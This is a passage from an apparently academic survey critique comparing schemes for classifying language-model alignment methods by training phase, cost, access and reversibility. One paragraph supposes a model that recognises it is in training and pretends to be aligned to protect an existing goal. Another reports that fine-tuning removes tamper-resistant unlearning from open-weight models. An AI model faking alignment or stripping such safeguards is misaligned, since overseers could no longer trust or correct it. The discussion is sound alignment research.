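The two-way classification puts training-time methods that require a company with trillions of tokens of text in the same class as those a student can carry out with one graphics processor. This is probably its most serious loss for someone deciding what to do. The table takes its times from Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model and its pretraining costs from Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models.

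| | Base-model developer | Fine-tuner | User or application developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical methods | Filtering, tagging and adding text | Demonstrations, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning | Prompts, guided decoding, output checks |
| Cost | About $35,000 for a small research model | From a few processor hours to a large reinforcement learning run | No training, but often more computation for each answer |
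| Time to try a change | About 47 days | About 9 days for the full post-training, much less for a small run | A new prompt affects the next answer |
| Can they reverse it themselves? | Only by training again | Yes, by returning to the earlier weights | Yes, at once |
| Can others remove it from a model with public weights? | With more training, and for filtering also the missing data | Often with little fine-tuning | Yes, by leaving it out |

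Slow experiments are a bigger problem for pretraining than the cost of any one run. A team that discovers a mistake in its filter 47 days into a run must either keep the mistake or start again, while someone who writes a bad system prompt can fix it within an hour.

Pan and colleagues make a good case for training-free methods, which often need no labelled data and let a developer switch goals without retraining the model. They acknowledge that adapters, small sets of added weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, have made fine-tuning much cheaper, but fine-tuning still requires data and access to the model.

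Prompts take up part of the model's context window. URIAL's system prompt and examples fill a quarter of the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2 13B can handle. Newer models have much more room, and the same text takes up less than 2 per cent of Olmo 3's limit. Guided decoding usually needs access to the model's probabilities or internal activity, so customers of a closed model can't use many versions of it.

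A content filter is separate from the weights, so a developer can change it quickly, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it. Methods that change the weights can also be undone. According to Casper and Mindermann, attackers overcame even leading tamper-resistant unlearning methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. This matters more as open-weight models improve, and Casper and Mindermann put them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks. Public weights can't be recalled, so the developer has to build in any lasting protection before release.

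But the boundary between the first two columns isn't fixed. Someone with access to a base model can continue its pretraining. Tice and colleagues' final run of 1 billion tokens would cost about $64, assuming their rate of $1.75 per processor hour and a cost proportional to tokens. People who never train a base model can also write documents or build filters for those who do. Casper and Mindermann consider filters for child abuse material and bioweapon protocols a natural subject for cooperation, because the filters are easy to share and no developer benefits from having such text in its data.

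### Effects that depend on more than one phase

Some methods, such as conditional pretraining and Safety Reflection Pretraining, need work in several phases. A more general problem is that the effect of one phase can depend on what happens in another, even when each method clearly fits one category.

Baines and colleagues tested this with a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. They gave one copy the documents about the charter and a control copy unrelated text, then trained both on assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. With supervised fine-tuning, the midtrained copy followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than the control when the charter and price conflicted. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both copies usually chose the cheaper crew.

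When the team also let the model reason before answering, the charter documents helped moderately before any reinforcement learning and slightly less after 256 steps of it. In its reasoning, the midtrained model often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The team could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

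There is therefore no single answer to how well alignment midtraining or reinforcement learning works. A reader who compared one number for each method in this experiment would miss most of what happened. The two-way classification encourages such comparisons, particularly in papers that present inference-time methods as an alternative to training. Dividing training into more phases wouldn't solve the problem, because a list of phases also leaves out the interactions between them.

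### The case for keeping two classes

The best argument for the two-way classification is that most people who want to align a model start from one that already exists. They first have to work out whether they can and should change its weights. The answer determines what access they need, whether they have to collect training data, and whether they can serve several users from one copy of the model. For this purpose, they can treat pretraining as a fixed property of the model.

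Post-training also weakens many effects of pretraining, so testing only base models will overestimate those effects. Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality questionnaire as well as the questions about misalignment. Post-training removed most of the differences in personality traits, including the dark triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In OpenAI's larger experiment, the models showed no significant differences in agentic tasks after reasoning training.

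Baines and colleagues found the same weakness in a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4, whose rules include ending every line with two semicolons and allowing a third truth value, "Perhaps". They midtrained models on documents about eight such rules and then fine-tuned them on examples that used only four. The models became better at the four rules in the examples but followed the other four less often than before fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning never contradicted them.

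There is little evidence from the largest models. The models in most controlled pretraining studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and researchers rarely repeat a run to see how much the results vary. The effects could be stronger or weaker in larger models. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining changed the behaviour of their larger models but not of their smallest, which had 4 billion parameters, with any amount of text up to 50 million tokens. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the influence of pretraining grows with size, but they tested this only up to 7 billion parameters. Until someone publishes a comparable experiment on a leading model, an author can reasonably treat alignment during pretraining as a research direction rather than an established class of methods.

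These arguments justify leaving pretraining out of a guide for people who start with a finished model, but not presenting the remaining classes as a complete list of ways to align a language model. Thin evidence is a reason to describe pretraining methods cautiously, but a general survey still needs to mention them so that base-model developers know the option exists. Calling the first class "post-training" instead of "training-time" would remove much of the confusion without any drawback.

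Pretraining could also matter for safety even if post-training eventually produces equally good scores. A model that recognises it is in training could pretend to be aligned to protect a goal it already has. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that starts post-training close to the intended values would be less likely to acquire a bad goal early on and then protect it. They did not test this, but if they are right, two models with the same final score could differ in whether they are aligned or only pretending to be.

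### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A stronger theoretical argument for training-free alignment is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou and others proposed it in 2023 when they introduced LIMA, a model that learned to act as an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. URIAL went further by replacing the fine-tuning with a prompt. Pan and colleagues cite both results as reasons to study training-free methods, since there may be no need to change the weights if alignment is mostly about style.

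The same hypothesis makes pretraining more important, as URIAL's dependence on a good base model suggests, because pretraining determines what a prompt or a short round of fine-tuning can select from. So someone who uses the hypothesis to defend inference-time methods has less reason than most to leave out pretraining.

A single system prompt can have very different effects on different models. Tice and colleagues told several post-trained models that they were a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. This lowered the misaligned rate of Llama 2 7B from 44 to 19 per cent and that of Olmo 2 7B from 17 to 8, but the rate of their own model with ordinary pretraining data only fell from 35 to 34. The comparison shows that a prompt's effect depends heavily on the model's earlier training, though not which stage of training is responsible, because the models differ in post-training as well as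 pretraining.

One reply is that the hypothesis concerns knowledge and abilities, not propensities. Pretraining could teach a model how both honest and dishonest people act, and later training could determine which of them the assistant resembles. The 164 examples that changed the choice of crews fit this view, since the model was already capable of both ways of choosing. On this reading, correcting a propensity takes so little data that rebuilding the pretraining set is unnecessary.

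But a propensity that can be corrected with little data may be just as easy to corrupt. Ji and colleagues also describe current alignment as superficial, as a warning that a shallow change is easy to reverse. A company that controls its model and checks every update can accept a shallow change, but one that publishes the weights has no control over later fine-tuning.

A different reply is that the hypothesis fits the post-training of 2023 better than today's. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples may teach little more than style, but reinforcement learning on the scale of Olmo 3.1 Think could plausibly teach new ways of solving problems. If so, the hypothesis gives less support both to prompting as a substitute for training and to the claim that pretraining determines most of the outcome.

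The hypothesis might also hold for a helpful tone but not for how a model behaves in a long task where it could cheat. URIAL does well on chat benchmarks, but they can't settle that question.

### Eight methods under three schemes

The table sorts eight methods in three ways. The three-phase scheme sorts them by their position in training and counts midtraining as part of pretraining. The last scheme sorts them by what a person changes directly (data, objective, weights or outputs) and who can change it. In "transferred weight changes", researchers train a base model on documents and add the resulting weight changes to a finished assistant.

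| Method | Two-way scheme | Three-phase scheme | What changes, and who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training-time, if the class includes pretraining | Pretraining | Data; base-model developer |
| Conditional pretraining | Both | Pretraining, then use | Data, then outputs through a tag; base-model developer, then whoever writes the prompt |
| Alignment documents throughout pretraining | Training-time, if the class includes pretraining | Pretraining | Data; base-model developer |
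| Alignment documents added to a released base model | Training-time | Pretraining | Data; anyone with the base weights |
| Safety Reflection Pretraining | Both | All three | Data and outputs; base-model developer, then fine-tuner |
| DPO | Training-time | Post-training | Data and objective; anyone who can fine-tune the model |
| Transferred weight changes | Training-time | Pretraining, applied after post-training | Weights; anyone with the base and assistant weights |
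| System prompt | Inference-time | Use | Outputs, through the input; application developer or user |

The three-phase scheme fixes the most obvious loss by giving filtering and alignment documents their own category, which reminds readers that someone chose what the base model would learn. It is also easy to explain. But it puts a 47-day pretraining run in the same class as a $64 addition to a released model, so a method's class does little to show who can use it. The scheme also needs a rule for classifying midtraining, and that rule fails for transferred weight changes.

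Sorting methods by what changes and who can change it handles access better. It separates the two uses of alignment documents, even though the documents and the training objective can be identical, and it allows a method to have several entries. It also shows policymakers whom a rule would have to cover. For example, a requirement to filter virology papers has to apply to the base-model developer, while a requirement to display a warning can apply to the company that runs the application.

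This scheme has its own awkward cases. All training changes the weights, so "weights" has to mean changing them directly, as pruning does. Filtering can count as a change to the data or to the objective, depending on whether the developer deletes the text or masks it in the loss. A system prompt changes the input, which isn't one of the four categories, and belongs under outputs only because of its effect. The people in the last column can also change. When a company publishes its weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use DPO on the model, which previously only the company's staff and approved customers could do.

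None of the schemes records how long an effect lasts. A system prompt's effect ends when someone deletes the prompt, but how long the effects of training last depends on later training and the behaviour in question. A survey could add a column for persistence, but each entry would have to include the attack and the test that produced the result.
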